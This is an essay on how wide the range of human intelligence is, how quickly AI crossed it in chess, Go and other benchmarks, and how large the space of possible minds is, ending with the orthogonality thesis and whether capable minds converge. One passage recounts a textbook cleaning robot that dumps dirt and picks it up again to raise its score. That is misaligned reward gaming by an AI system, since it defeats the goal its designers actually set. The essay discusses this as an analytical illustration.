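Yudkowsky argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they only deal with other humans. He draws a longer line with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and minds far more intelligent than any human further right. The two humans are almost at the same point on this line. A chimpanzee could not tell which of them was the genius, and both had a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

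When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky thinks the right-hand side is for minds such as a Jupiter-sized computer. He admits that his examples come from fiction, so they are no evidence that such minds are possible. How much humans differ in intelligence is a separate question from how far other minds could surpass them. Einstein could be close to the village idiot even if nothing could surpass Einstein, and vastly more intelligent minds could be possible even if humans differed enormously from one another.

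Scott Alexander's essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises Yudkowsky's claim in more objective terms. In his summary, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, whether measured by neurons, brain structure, the work evolution had to do or performance on tasks.

Neuron counts partly support this. Replying to *why so much variance in human intelligence*, an essay by Ben Pace, one reader noted that a mouse has about 75 million neurons and a human about 85 billion, while the standard deviation of human brain size (the typical distance from the average) is about 10%. If each standard deviation multiplies the number of neurons by 1.1, the distance from mouse to human is

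log(85,000,000,000 / 75,000,000) / log(1.1) ≈ 74 standard deviations.

A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, which is only about 12 standard deviations below the human average. In a random group of a million people, the largest and smallest brains would be nearly 10 standard deviations apart. By this measure, the mouse is as far from humans as Yudkowsky's chart shows, but the chimpanzee is closer.

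### Differences in performance

The claim that the human range is narrow is weakest for performance. In AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, Katja Grace collects evidence that the human range is wide compared with the range of ability below it. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

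Some of these figures exaggerate the differences in underlying ability. A student who scores zero in the Putnam competition may know far more mathematics than most people, because even its easiest questions are hard. Small advantages can also multiply. If a researcher's output of papers is the product of five abilities, from choosing the problem to presenting the result, someone 1.6 times as good at each will be about 10 times as productive (1.6⁵ ≈ 10). Grace warns that it is unclear how much of such gaps comes from general ability and how much from training or other traits.

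The same differences between brains also have much larger consequences in modern society than they once did. Another of Pace's readers argued that in a small tribe, most people would have found food, shelter and a partner, and even the leader would not have lived very differently from the rest. Today the most able people can work on moon rockets.

Yudkowsky's chart and Grace can both be right, because the chart mainly compares brain designs while Grace compares results. Forecasters need to know how much work it takes to improve a machine from the level of a weak human to that of the best human, and neither comparison quite gives them that.

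### Learning ability and broken parts

Matthew Barnett argues in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* that people who dispute the range of human ability confuse the ability to learn with competence at things already learned. Magnus Carlsen would beat him easily at chess, but Carlsen has played for hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all. Most people read at similar speeds and follow lectures at a similar pace, and almost nobody becomes an expert without long practice. Barnett concludes that humans differ much less in how fast they learn than in what they can do.

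He also considers a bolder version, that most people could learn whatever the best can learn if they really tried. He quotes the educator Sal Khan, who says that only about 15% of people in Western Europe could read 400 years ago. A literate priest of the time might have guessed that 20 or 30% of people were capable of it, which would have been far too low. People today may similarly underestimate how many could learn calculus.

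Pace's experience suggests otherwise, since he has tried to teach mathematics to people who never mastered basic fractions. Barnett grants that some people cannot learn certain subjects, and explains this with an idea from Grace. Suppose a factory has 100 identical machines and somebody breaks a different random part in each. Some machines stop, some slow down and some work as before, although their designs are still nearly identical. In people, the broken parts could be harmful mutations. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so a population always carries some.

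This explains how one design can produce a wide range of ability, but it also limits what we can infer from the range. A machine that gets worse when a part breaks would not necessarily get better if a part were added. Grace's extreme example is a brain-dead person, whose brain may have almost the same structure as a healthy one. That similarity does not imply that it would be easy to turn an AI with the abilities of a dead person into one with the abilities of a living one.

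Barnett defines broken parts too broadly when he includes procrastination and boredom. By that definition, every slow learner has something broken, so no observation could count against the theory. A fair test would measure the faults independently, for example by counting the harmful mutations a person carries, and then check whether people with few faults learn at nearly the same rate.

How humans compare with machines also depends on whether we measure learning or competence. According to Barnett, AlphaGo took a hundred million games to reach the level of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. The program matched Lee's competence but learned about 2,000 times less from each game.

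### How small genetic differences add up

Mental test scores, like height, depend on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect. A simplified model shows how much these effects could add up to. Suppose 1,000 genes affect an ability, and each comes in two equally common versions, one helpful and one neutral. Everyone has two copies of each of these genes, or 2,000 in all, and each helpful copy adds one unit of ability.

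The average person has 1,000 helpful copies. If the copies are independent of one another, their number varies like the number of heads in 2,000 coin flips:

standard deviation = √(2,000 × ½ × ½) = √500 ≈ 22 units

About 95% of people have between 956 and 1,044 helpful copies. The best possible genotype has all 2,000, which is 1,000 more than the average, or about 45 standard deviations above it. The chance that a given person has this genotype is 1 in 4¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 603 digits. Among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the highest count would be only about 1,150.

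The gap is so large because everybody has nearly equal numbers of helpful and neutral copies. With n genes instead of 1,000, the best genotype lies √(2n) standard deviations above the average, so the ceiling for an ability that depends on 10,000 genes would be even higher, at about 141 standard deviations.

A gain of 45 standard deviations would add about 670 points to an IQ score, at 15 points each. A score that high would be meaningless, because IQ only ranks people against other people.

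The simple addition should also fail long before it reaches 45 standard deviations. Researchers can only estimate a variant's effect in people whose other genes are fairly ordinary, and the effect may change when thousands of other genes change too. Suppose a person whose genetic score is x standard deviations above average has a true ability of x − x²/20. Someone at x = 2 has an ability of 1.8 instead of 2, a discrepancy a study could easily miss. But ability peaks at x = 10, where it is only 5, and at x = 45 it is −56, far below that of anyone alive.

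There are biological reasons to expect that selecting strongly for intelligence would have harmful side effects. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous. Genetic variants that each make neurons slightly more active might help individually but cause seizures in combination. Strong selection for other traits has caused similar problems in animals. Chickens bred for rapid growth, for example, often have weak legs and failing hearts.

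Even so, under this model the most able people so far may be a poor guide to the limits of the human design, because nobody has ever had more than a small excess of the helpful variants that already exist. Breeding experiments confirm that selection can take a trait well outside its original range. In Illinois, researchers have selected maize for oil content since 1896 and raised it from about 5% to about 20%. Nobody knows how far selection could raise human mental ability. If most of the relevant variants are mild faults, the best genotype would produce a brain without those faults, and the arithmetic cannot show how able that brain would be.

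### How long machines took to cross the range

Another way to estimate the width of the human range is to look at how long AI took to cross it. Most of the dates below come from AI Impacts.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, close to the world champion | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957, rating of about 800 | 2006, rating of 2902 (best human 2851) | about 49 |
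| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, best human | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998, beginner | 2019, high professional | about 21 |
| ImageNet, naming what is in a photograph | 2012, 15.3% errors (untrained human 19%) | 2015, 4.5% errors (trained human 5.1%) | 3 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | May 2025, 3.0% correct | February 2026, 84.6% correct (average human 60%) | under 1 |

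Chess has the best data, because players have Elo ratings that predict their results against one another. A player whose rating is 400 points higher than an opponent's should score about 91% (counting a draw as half a win). A beginner has a rating of about 800. Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating of any human, so a beginner could expect to score about one point in 160,000 games against him.

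AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that programs passed the top of the human range in 2006, when Rybka reached a higher rating than any human had. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but a single match does not show which player is stronger overall. The date when programs entered the human range is less certain, because the rating of 800 for a 1957 program comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

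Chess programs showed no sign of a leap or a barrier near the level of the best humans. Their ratings rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and by about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. These rates are approximate because machine ratings come from a different pool of players than human ratings.

The dates for the other games are rougher. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which rarely played in tournaments. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before illness forced him to withdraw, and it never beat him in a completed match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human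 range in English draughts* therefore treats 1994 as the year when Chinook was close to the best human, and describes the data as somewhat unreliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) ends the crossing at high professional level, short of the best human.

The human standards for ImageNet are even weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the untrained level on the median of five people (the researchers and a few friends) and the trained level on one person who had practised on a few hundred images. Nobody labels photographs competitively, so a talented human might do much better, in which case AI took longer than three years to cross the human range.

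Progress was much faster on ARC-AGI-2. At the end of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported 24% for the best entry and 37.6% for the best commercial model it had verified. Google then announced that *Gemini 3 Deep Think* had scored 84.6%, and the foundation verified this score too. It is well above the average person's score but not the top of the human range, because ARC Prize chose only puzzles that at least two people had solved.

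The board games show that AI does not have to pass through the human range quickly. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming dull to seeming brilliant. He adds that AI has spent less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years, between those levels. That is slower than the days or weeks some people expected, but faster than AI's progress through the human range in chess.

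### Why crossing times are a poor ruler

How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on the amount of research effort as well as the width of the range. If a task takes 1,000 researcher-years, ten researchers need a century and a thousand need one year. In the 1950s, only a few small groups worked on chess programs, and their machines were very slow. The 2025 ARC Prize competition drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, not counting the large companies working on the same puzzles.

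Hardware has a similar effect. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew about 24-million-fold between 1957 and 2006. Chess programmers spent much of those 49 years waiting for better machines, which anyone starting now already has. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero began with random moves and surpassed the strongest existing chess program after about four hours of training. It crossed the entire human range in that time, but only because researchers had spent decades developing the methods and chips it used.

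The starting dates also explain part of the difference between 49 years for chess and nine months for ARC-AGI-2. The count for chess starts when computers could barely do anything. Researchers design new tests to be just beyond current systems, so the count for ARC-AGI-2 starts in 2025, when AI could already write programs and solve difficult mathematics problems.

A system's progress can also slow near human level because of what it learns from, even if the range of human ability is narrow. Language models learn from human writing. Ordinary writing is plentiful, so a model can learn to imitate an ordinary writer fairly easily, but text that shows how the best minds think is scarce, so progress could slow near the top of the human range as examples run out. A system that learned mainly from its own experience, as AlphaZero did, would not have this problem.

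For these reasons, the crossing times cannot establish how wide the human range is. They do show that in some domains it is wide enough for people to notice machines within it for years. AI Impacts cautions that this may not continue if the cause of progress changes, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

### From ape to human

Evolution has already taken one kind of mind from the level of an ape to that of a human, and how it did so may indicate how much a better brain adds to ability. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues measured one part of the difference by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. They found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, compared with an estimated 28 billion in the chimpanzee's.

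In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so a primate with 86 billion of them should have a brain about as heavy as a human's. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel therefore called the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain".

However, more neurons do not always mean more intelligence, and a neuron count leaves out how the neurons are connected. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Even in the cerebral cortex, which does much of the reasoning, long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons as humans by one estimate.

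Brain size also predicts too small a gap between humans and chimpanzees. The reader who compared brain sizes estimated that brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3 among humans, so a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score about 4.5 points higher. If the same slope held down to the size of a chimpanzee's brain, which is 12 standard deviations below the human average, a chimpanzee would have an IQ of about 46. Many people with that score can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can. Either the slope changes outside the human range, or something besides size separates the two species.

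In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues looked for that difference by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some problems were physical, such as keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. Children and chimpanzees both solved about 68% of these, and orangutans 59%. Other problems were social, such as copying a solution they had been shown or understanding what somebody was pointing at. The children solved about 74% of these, and the apes about half as many.

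The result suggests that young humans outperform apes mainly at learning from others. But human experimenters ran the tests, which may have made the social problems easier for the children. Most of the apes were also much older than the children. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems too, but the experiment cannot show whether that is because their brains have matured or because other people have taught them.

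### Better brains or accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success mainly to culture, the knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to. Individuals are surprisingly helpless without it. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared correctly. Local people had known how to do this for generations, but Burke and Wills did not, and both died.

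*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange that was partly about the same question. The economist Robin Hanson attributed much of human success to people's ability to share and accumulate what they learn, while Yudkowsky attributed it to better brains. Yudkowsky argued that a chimpanzee raised in a human home sees plenty of human culture but never learns algebra. He also argued that evolution improved the human brain within a few million years, apparently without needing more and more time for each gain.

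Most likely, changes in the brain made it possible for culture to accumulate, and culture then supplied most of the ability that people now have. Better brains alone cannot account for modern technology, because humans had brains about as large as today's for at least 200,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote. Culture cannot be the whole explanation either, since a child and a chimpanzee raised in the same house develop very different abilities.

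On this account, a small improvement in the brain could have had an enormous effect. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction r of the skills it inherits and invents one more. The number of skills levels off at 1/(1 − r), which is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9, and 100 if r is 0.99. If r is 1, no skills are lost and the number grows without limit. A species only slightly better at copying skills than another could therefore eventually build telescopes, while the other would stay with a handful of tools.

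### What the ape comparison implies for better minds

If human intelligence is mostly due to a larger brain, there is no obvious reason for the gains to stop at 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) notes that evolution had to save energy and keep babies' heads small enough for birth, and that designers of machines face neither limit in the same form. Evolution therefore stopped where it did at least partly for reasons unrelated to the best possible size for a mind. But the example of the pilot whale suggests that adding neurons may achieve little if they are not organised for the right tasks.

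If a few changes in organisation made the difference, one more could have as large an effect. This would make quality superintelligence, thinking that is better in kind than human thinking, more plausible. It would also make the size of the next gain very hard to predict, since nobody knows what the earlier changes were or whether many more like them remain.

If most of modern humans' ability comes from culture, a better brain might add surprisingly little to what a single machine could do by itself. An AI system that learns from human writing also starts with much of the culture that separates a modern human from a lone hunter, so it cannot get that benefit again. To go beyond humans, it would have to make new discoveries, which takes experiments and time. A large population of machines that shared everything they learned could still accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, because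 they could copy knowledge directly instead of teaching it.

The threshold explanation should lower expectations of another leap as large as the one from ape to human. Humans are already above the threshold, so better learning would make knowledge grow faster but would not turn stagnation into growth. A mind three times the size of a human one might therefore surpass humans by much less than humans surpass chimpanzees.

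None of this implies that humans are near the upper limit. Pace passes on an argument that humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed for advanced technology. Culture changes much faster than brains evolve, so a species should develop technology almost as soon as it is intelligent enough, before it has time to evolve much more intelligence. One reader replied that a somewhat less able species might also have developed it, only more slowly, which would leave humans some way above the minimum. Even if that is right, we can't estimate how much better a mind could be from the speed at which humans built a civilisation.

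## How large the space of possible minds is

A mind can differ from human minds without being better or worse. It might share its memories with a hundred copies of itself, or want something that no person has ever wanted. Mind design space is the set of all possible mind designs, and people who write about AI often say that it is enormous and that humans occupy a tiny part of it. The implications depend on how they measure the space, and on whether we can infer anything from its size about the minds that will actually exist.

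### From a dividing line to a map

The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed the idea of a space of possible minds in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). People had long argued about where to draw the line between things that have minds and things that don't. Sloman thought they should stop looking for one and, according to Ball's *The Book of Minds* (2022), examine the detailed similarities and differences between systems instead. A thermostat could then go near one edge of the space without anyone having to decide whether it has a mind.

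Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do, including internal processes such as recognising a face, and then explain these abilities by treating each mind as a virtual machine, described by the operations it carries out rather than by its physical parts. He expected the space of possible minds to have many sharp boundaries, because some differences in design are not a matter of degree. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, lists the properties Sloman used to divide the space, such as whether a mind can make logical inferences, model other minds, put off a goal or be reprogrammed.

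In later work, Sloman paired the space of designs with a "niche space" of the requirements that a design might have to meet. No design is best for every niche, and comparing two designs usually reveals trade-offs. For example, a mind that reacts in a few hundredths of a second without ever deliberating suits a fly but not a judge.

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew three maps of this kind: one for living systems that mostly lack neurons, one for brains and artificial agents, and one for humans working with AI. The first includes the slime mould *Physarum*, a single giant cell that can find a short route through a maze to food. On all three maps, the systems that exist form clusters with large empty regions between them. The researchers attribute these gaps to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of design. They regard the gaps on the first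 map mostly as possible designs that neither evolution nor people have produced. But that map's axes have no units, and each system's position is only relative to the others, so nobody can say how large a gap is. Nor can anyone say that humans occupy a "tiny" region without first choosing a way to measure distance between minds.

### Yudkowsky's nested regions

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, draws all humans as a single dot, because they share one inherited design. The dot lies inside a series of larger regions:

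- Transhuman minds may be much smarter than people but would still be recognisable as people.
- Posthuman minds are everything that a transhuman mind might grow into.
- Minds in general also include AIs too strange to count as posthuman.
- Optimisation processes are anything that steers towards particular results. Natural selection belongs here, since it designs eyes and wings without being a mind.

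Yudkowsky concludes that "What will AIs do?" is a trick question, because "AI" covers nearly the whole space of possible minds, like a word for everything that isn't a duck. He thinks any two AI designs might be less similar than a person and a petunia. People and petunias both rely on ATP synthase, a molecular machine that supplies cells with usable energy. It has hardly changed in two billion years because so many other genes came to depend on it. AI designs need not share any such inheritance.

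Phil Goetz, a reader, agreed that the space of minds is very large but rejected this argument for it, because ATP synthase is a building block and the same blocks can make very different things. *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu both contain the word "the", but this does not make them more alike than two plays from different countries. Another reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that evolution locks old parts in place, while AI designers can start afresh. This is true, but it only removes one reason to expect AI designs to be similar. Whether they differ also depends on what the designers are trying to build and which methods work. Petunias also have no minds, so they are a poor comparison for judging how much minds can differ.

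Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had never defined "mind". Human brains counted as minds, evolution did not, and AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest Legg–Hutter score, might or might not. The reader suggested dropping the word. A vague definition makes claims about all minds impossible to test. Someone who says that all minds feel curiosity can dismiss an incurious machine as not really a mind, a move Yudkowsky himself warns against. Sloman's approach avoids the problem because it compares systems without first sorting them into minds and other things.

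### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy defines a mind as an intelligence that exists in some physical or virtual form and has knowledge about its environment. He assumes that software could accurately simulate any human or animal mind, so that every mind corresponds to a program. Every program is a string of zeros and ones, which can be read as a whole number. A computer could therefore go through the whole numbers one by one and list those that encode a mind, and every possible mind would eventually appear on the list.

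It is difficult to recognise which programs are minds. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Yampolskiy suggests setting a time limit for each check so that the computer always finishes, but it might then reject a mind that needed longer than the limit to do anything intelligent.

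He also proves that there are infinitely many minds. If a mind's favourite number is N, a copy whose favourite number is N + 1 is a different mind, and repeating this change gives an endless series of different minds. Making each mind pause one nanosecond longer than the last between steps of its thinking gives another such series.

The proofs work, but an infinite number of minds implies little, because two minds that differ only in their favourite number are the same for almost every purpose. Yampolskiy says that humans are only a small part of the infinite range of minds, but this is true of any finite group, including all the AI systems ever built. Those systems could all be very similar to humans and still make up a vanishingly small share of the space.

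### Human-likeness and consciousness

The cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan drew a simpler map in his essay *Conscious Exotica* (2016). One axis shows how humanlike a thing's behaviour is, and the other shows its capacity for consciousness. A brick is at the bottom of both, humans are high on both, and other animals are mostly in between, so the familiar cases lie roughly along a diagonal.

The map is most useful for thinking about minds away from that diagonal. An AI could behave very much like a person without being conscious, while "conscious exotica" would be conscious but extremely unlike any living thing on Earth. Closer to Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds* quotes Shanahan as placing such minds at the edge of a "void of inscrutability", where people can no longer make sense of a mind at all.

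A single axis for consciousness may be too simple. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, points out that several aspects of consciousness occur together in humans but could occur separately in an AI. A machine might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer. It is unclear whether that machine belongs above or below a mouse, which notices less but can feel pain. As with intelligence, placing both on one axis requires deciding how much each aspect counts.

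### The counting argument

Yudkowsky uses the size of the space to argue against generalising about minds. He considers only minds whose design can be specified in a trillion bits or less. That is 125 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Each bit has two possible values, so there are about

2^(1,000,000,000,000)

designs, a number with some 301 billion digits. A claim that all minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give 2^(1,000,000,000) designs.

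Claims about all possible minds need strong support. For example, the claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind would value beauty covers designs nobody has imagined, and one counterexample would refute it. Supporting it requires a reason why intelligence itself would lead to valuing beauty. It isn't enough that every highly intelligent being so far has valued beauty, because all of them were human. Arbital adds that people can still make claims about most minds. Even if most designs have some unwelcome property, engineers may be able to find an unusual one that lacks it.

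But this huge number overstates how many different minds are possible, because it includes every string of bits, and most strings are not working programs, let alone minds. Many working programs also behave identically. If a mind's program takes up 900 billion bits and never reads the remaining 100 billion, there are 2^(100,000,000,000) ways to fill the unused space, and all of them give the same mind.

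The word "chances" also suggests that each design is a separate lottery ticket. If each of 10,000 minds had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking some rule, the chance that none of them broke it would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000.

If each of 2^(1,000,000,000,000) possible minds had a small, independent chance of being an exception to a claim about all minds, the probability that the claim is true would be practically zero. But cases are not independent when one reason covers them all. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers above 2, and none of them is prime, because every one is divisible by 2.

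Some claims are true of every possible mind of a given size. One reader pointed out that no mind of a trillion bits can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The reader admitted that this limit applies to everything and so reveals little about minds in particular, but other limits affect how a mind can think. A mind with N bits of memory has only 2^N possible states. If it uses no randomness and receives no input, it must return to an earlier state after at most 2^N steps and then repeat the same thoughts forever.

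Physics rules out other designs. No signal travels faster than light, so a mind as wide as the Earth's orbit would need about 17 minutes to send a message across itself. It could not run a single train of thought across its whole width at human speed. Yudkowsky partly allows for such limits, since he claims only that for "almost any" logically consistent property, some possible mind has it.

A possible design can also be useless in practice. A program of well under a trillion bits can play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, but even the fastest computer running it would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose the first move.

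Counting possible designs doesn't help predict which ones people will build. Suppose that a property depends on making 30 of Arbital's billion binary choices a particular way. Only one design in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, has the property, but that is still 2^(999,999,970) designs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Neither figure gives the probability that the next AI will have the property, because engineers don't choose designs at random. If every company makes those 30 choices the same way, either all AI systems will have the property or none will.

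### How designs can differ

A list of the ways minds can differ is more informative than the number of possible designs. The table below draws on classifications that Yampolskiy collected, including one by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel based on how minds relate to bodies. It also draws on the writer Kevin Kelly's list, *A Taxonomy of Minds*, from The Technium.

| Dimension | Humans | Other possible designs |
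|---|---|---|
| Memory | fades and changes | keeps every fact it has learned |
| Number of bodies | one | several, a changing number, or none |
| Copying | impossible, since even identical twins have separate memories | exact copies, perhaps linked to one another |
| Access to its own code | almost none | reads and rewrites its own program |
| Unity of self | usually one self | a group whose members are also minds |
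| Goals | many, which change over a lifetime | one fixed goal, randomly changing goals, or none |
| Learning | gradual, throughout life | starts with vast knowledge, or cannot learn at all |

Even with only three options for each of the seven dimensions, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and humans have one of them. The total is far smaller than 2^(1,000,000,000,000), but any two combinations differ in a way that would matter to someone dealing with the mind.

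Some combinations of traits are harder to achieve than others. Yampolskiy points out that copies of a mind begin to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. To remain one self, they would have to keep exchanging what they learn, which becomes slower the farther apart they are. Kelly assumes that all minds, however powerful, face trade-offs, so a mind that is better in some ways will be worse in others. This is plausible for a design that already uses its resources well. But a poor design could improve in several ways at once, so trade-offs don't prevent one mind from being better than another at everything.

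### The octopus

The octopus is an existing example of a very different design. Its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. The two lineages therefore evolved large nervous systems separately.

A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than six times as many as a mouse but less than 1% as many as a human. Its neurons are also distributed very differently from a human's:

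| Part of the octopus | Approximate number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Eight arms | 350 million in total, or about 44 million per arm |
| Central brain | 45 million |
| Mostly the two optic lobes, which process vision | 105 million |

About 70% of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and each arm has nearly as many as the central brain. In humans, the spinal cord contains well under 1% of the neurons in the central nervous system.

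An octopus's arms can do a lot by themselves. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the nerve connection between an octopus's brain and an arm, then stimulated the arm. It extended with almost the same motion that an intact octopus uses to reach for something. Apparently the arm's own neurons can control the details of the movement, so the brain does not have to specify each bend.

An octopus's arms are partly independent, but its brain can direct a single arm when it needs to, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that the animal has nine minds, one in the head and one in each arm. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues tested octopuses with a transparent maze that an arm had to enter to reach food. The correct path led out of the water, so the arm could not find the food by taste, and the animal had to watch where the arm was going. Most of the octopuses learned to reach the food this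 way.

The octopus shows that intelligent behaviour does not require control as centralised as it is in humans. On most of the other dimensions in the table, the octopus is ordinary. It has one body, cannot copy itself or rewrite its own design, learns from experience, and pursues food, safety and mates. A program that could copy and edit itself would differ from humans in ways that no octopus does, even if its conversation seemed familiar.

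### Predicting a mind by imagining oneself in its place

People often predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same situation. This works fairly well because human minds are much alike. It goes wrong even with an octopus, because a person imagining eight arms will probably imagine controlling all of them from the head, whereas an octopus's arms are partly controlled by neurons in the arms themselves.

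Yudkowsky thinks people believe they know what any mind would do mainly because they imagine themselves in its place. They expect an AI to do what they would do, or they think of their own reasons for not doing something and conclude that no mind could do it. He compares this to imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the program's code and hands the code back if it disagrees. A real program has no such ghost, and it reconsiders its instructions only if something in its design makes it do so.

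A textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes a cleaning robot that scores points for the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can score more by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. People who imagine being the robot would expect it to stop once the floor is clean, because they would want a clean floor. Predicting the dumping requires looking at what the robot is designed to maximise and which actions are available to it. The same method predicts that a chess program will usually take an undefended queen, and it doesn't require imagining how the program feels about winning.

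Using humans as the standard can also distort our view of people. AISB's *Minds talk synopsis* (2026) warns against both anthropomorphising AI and devaluing human thought by treating it as a machine-like, algorithmic process.

Another of Yudkowsky's readers objected that if the best route to general AI turns out to be copying the brain, it would be silly not to anthropomorphise the result. The reader also argued that minds depend mostly on what they learn, so a clone of Einstein raised by wolves would have something like a clever wolf's mind. Someone replied that a wolf raised by Einsteins would not become an Einstein, because it lacks the brain for it. Both are right, since a mind depends on its design as well as its experience. Human intuition should therefore be more reliable for an AI that resembles people in both design and experience. But an AI could recognise objects the way people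 do and still have no fear of death, so anyone relying on that intuition has to check the resemblance for each trait.

Yudkowsky claims that asking what AIs will do is a trick question, which is true if "AIs" means every possible artificial mind. But people are usually asking about the systems that a few companies are likely to build with known methods in the next several years. That question is much narrower and can have a useful answer.

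### What the variety of designs implies about goals

Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something that a mind wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The thesis contradicts some people's expectation that any sufficiently intelligent mind will arrive at good goals, or at least at the same goals as other intelligent minds.

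A simple construction supports this thesis better than the width of mind design space, which Arbital treats as support. A huge number of possible designs does not by itself establish that every combination of ability and goal is among them. A standard chess program scores positions and looks for moves that lead to the highest score it can force. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will search just as deeply and skilfully for ways to lose. Any mind that keeps its goal separate from its planning could, in principle, have its goal reversed in the same way without losing ability.

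The construction doesn't show that all minds keep the two separate, or which goals are likely in the AI systems people build. The thesis is about what is possible, so it gives no reason to think a randomly chosen goal is as likely as a humane one.

One objection is that strange goals may be much harder to build than they sound. The usual illustration of the thesis is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that nobody knows how to define a paperclip for a machine that lacks human concepts, or how to keep the goal stable while the machine rewrites its own code, and suspected that human values would be easier to specify. Others replied that defining a paperclip is easy enough. One suggested bending ten centimetres of steel wire in three places, and another proposed sampling a million paperclips and using the 10,000 most similar ones as the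 standard.

These replies deal with the definition but not with keeping the goal stable. Even so, the objection shows only that some combinations of intelligence and goals are hard to build, not that they are impossible. It is also not very reassuring, because if engineers cannot make a self-modifying machine keep the goal of making paperclips, they may have the same trouble with a benevolent goal.

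## Whether capable minds end up alike

Evolution and engineers keep designs that work rather than picking at random from the space of possible minds, and there may be few that work. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved eyes separately, but both ended up with a lens that focuses light on a retina, because light behaves the same way for both. The eyes still differ in detail. Vertebrates have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, but octopuses don't, because their nerve fibres run behind it.

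The argument that capable minds converge runs as follows:

1. They face the same world, whose regularities do not depend on who is looking. Objects persist, and causes come before effects.
2. They face the same mathematics. Any mind that can factorise numbers will find that 91 is 7 × 13.
3. They have limited memory, energy and time, so they cannot store an answer for every situation and need compact rules.
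4. Few sets of compact rules work across a wide range of tasks, so minds that can do many things will share them.

The fourth step is the weakest. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries, so any mind that can add such numbers must use a rule. But the method children learn at school is only one of several that give the right answers. Requiring a mind to do more tasks eliminates some methods, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one.

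Minds could also become alike in some ways and not in others. At least four things could converge:

- concepts, the categories a mind uses, such as "tree" or "promise"
- internal architecture, the way its parts are organised and exchange information
- behaviour, what it does in a given situation
- goals, what it tries to bring about

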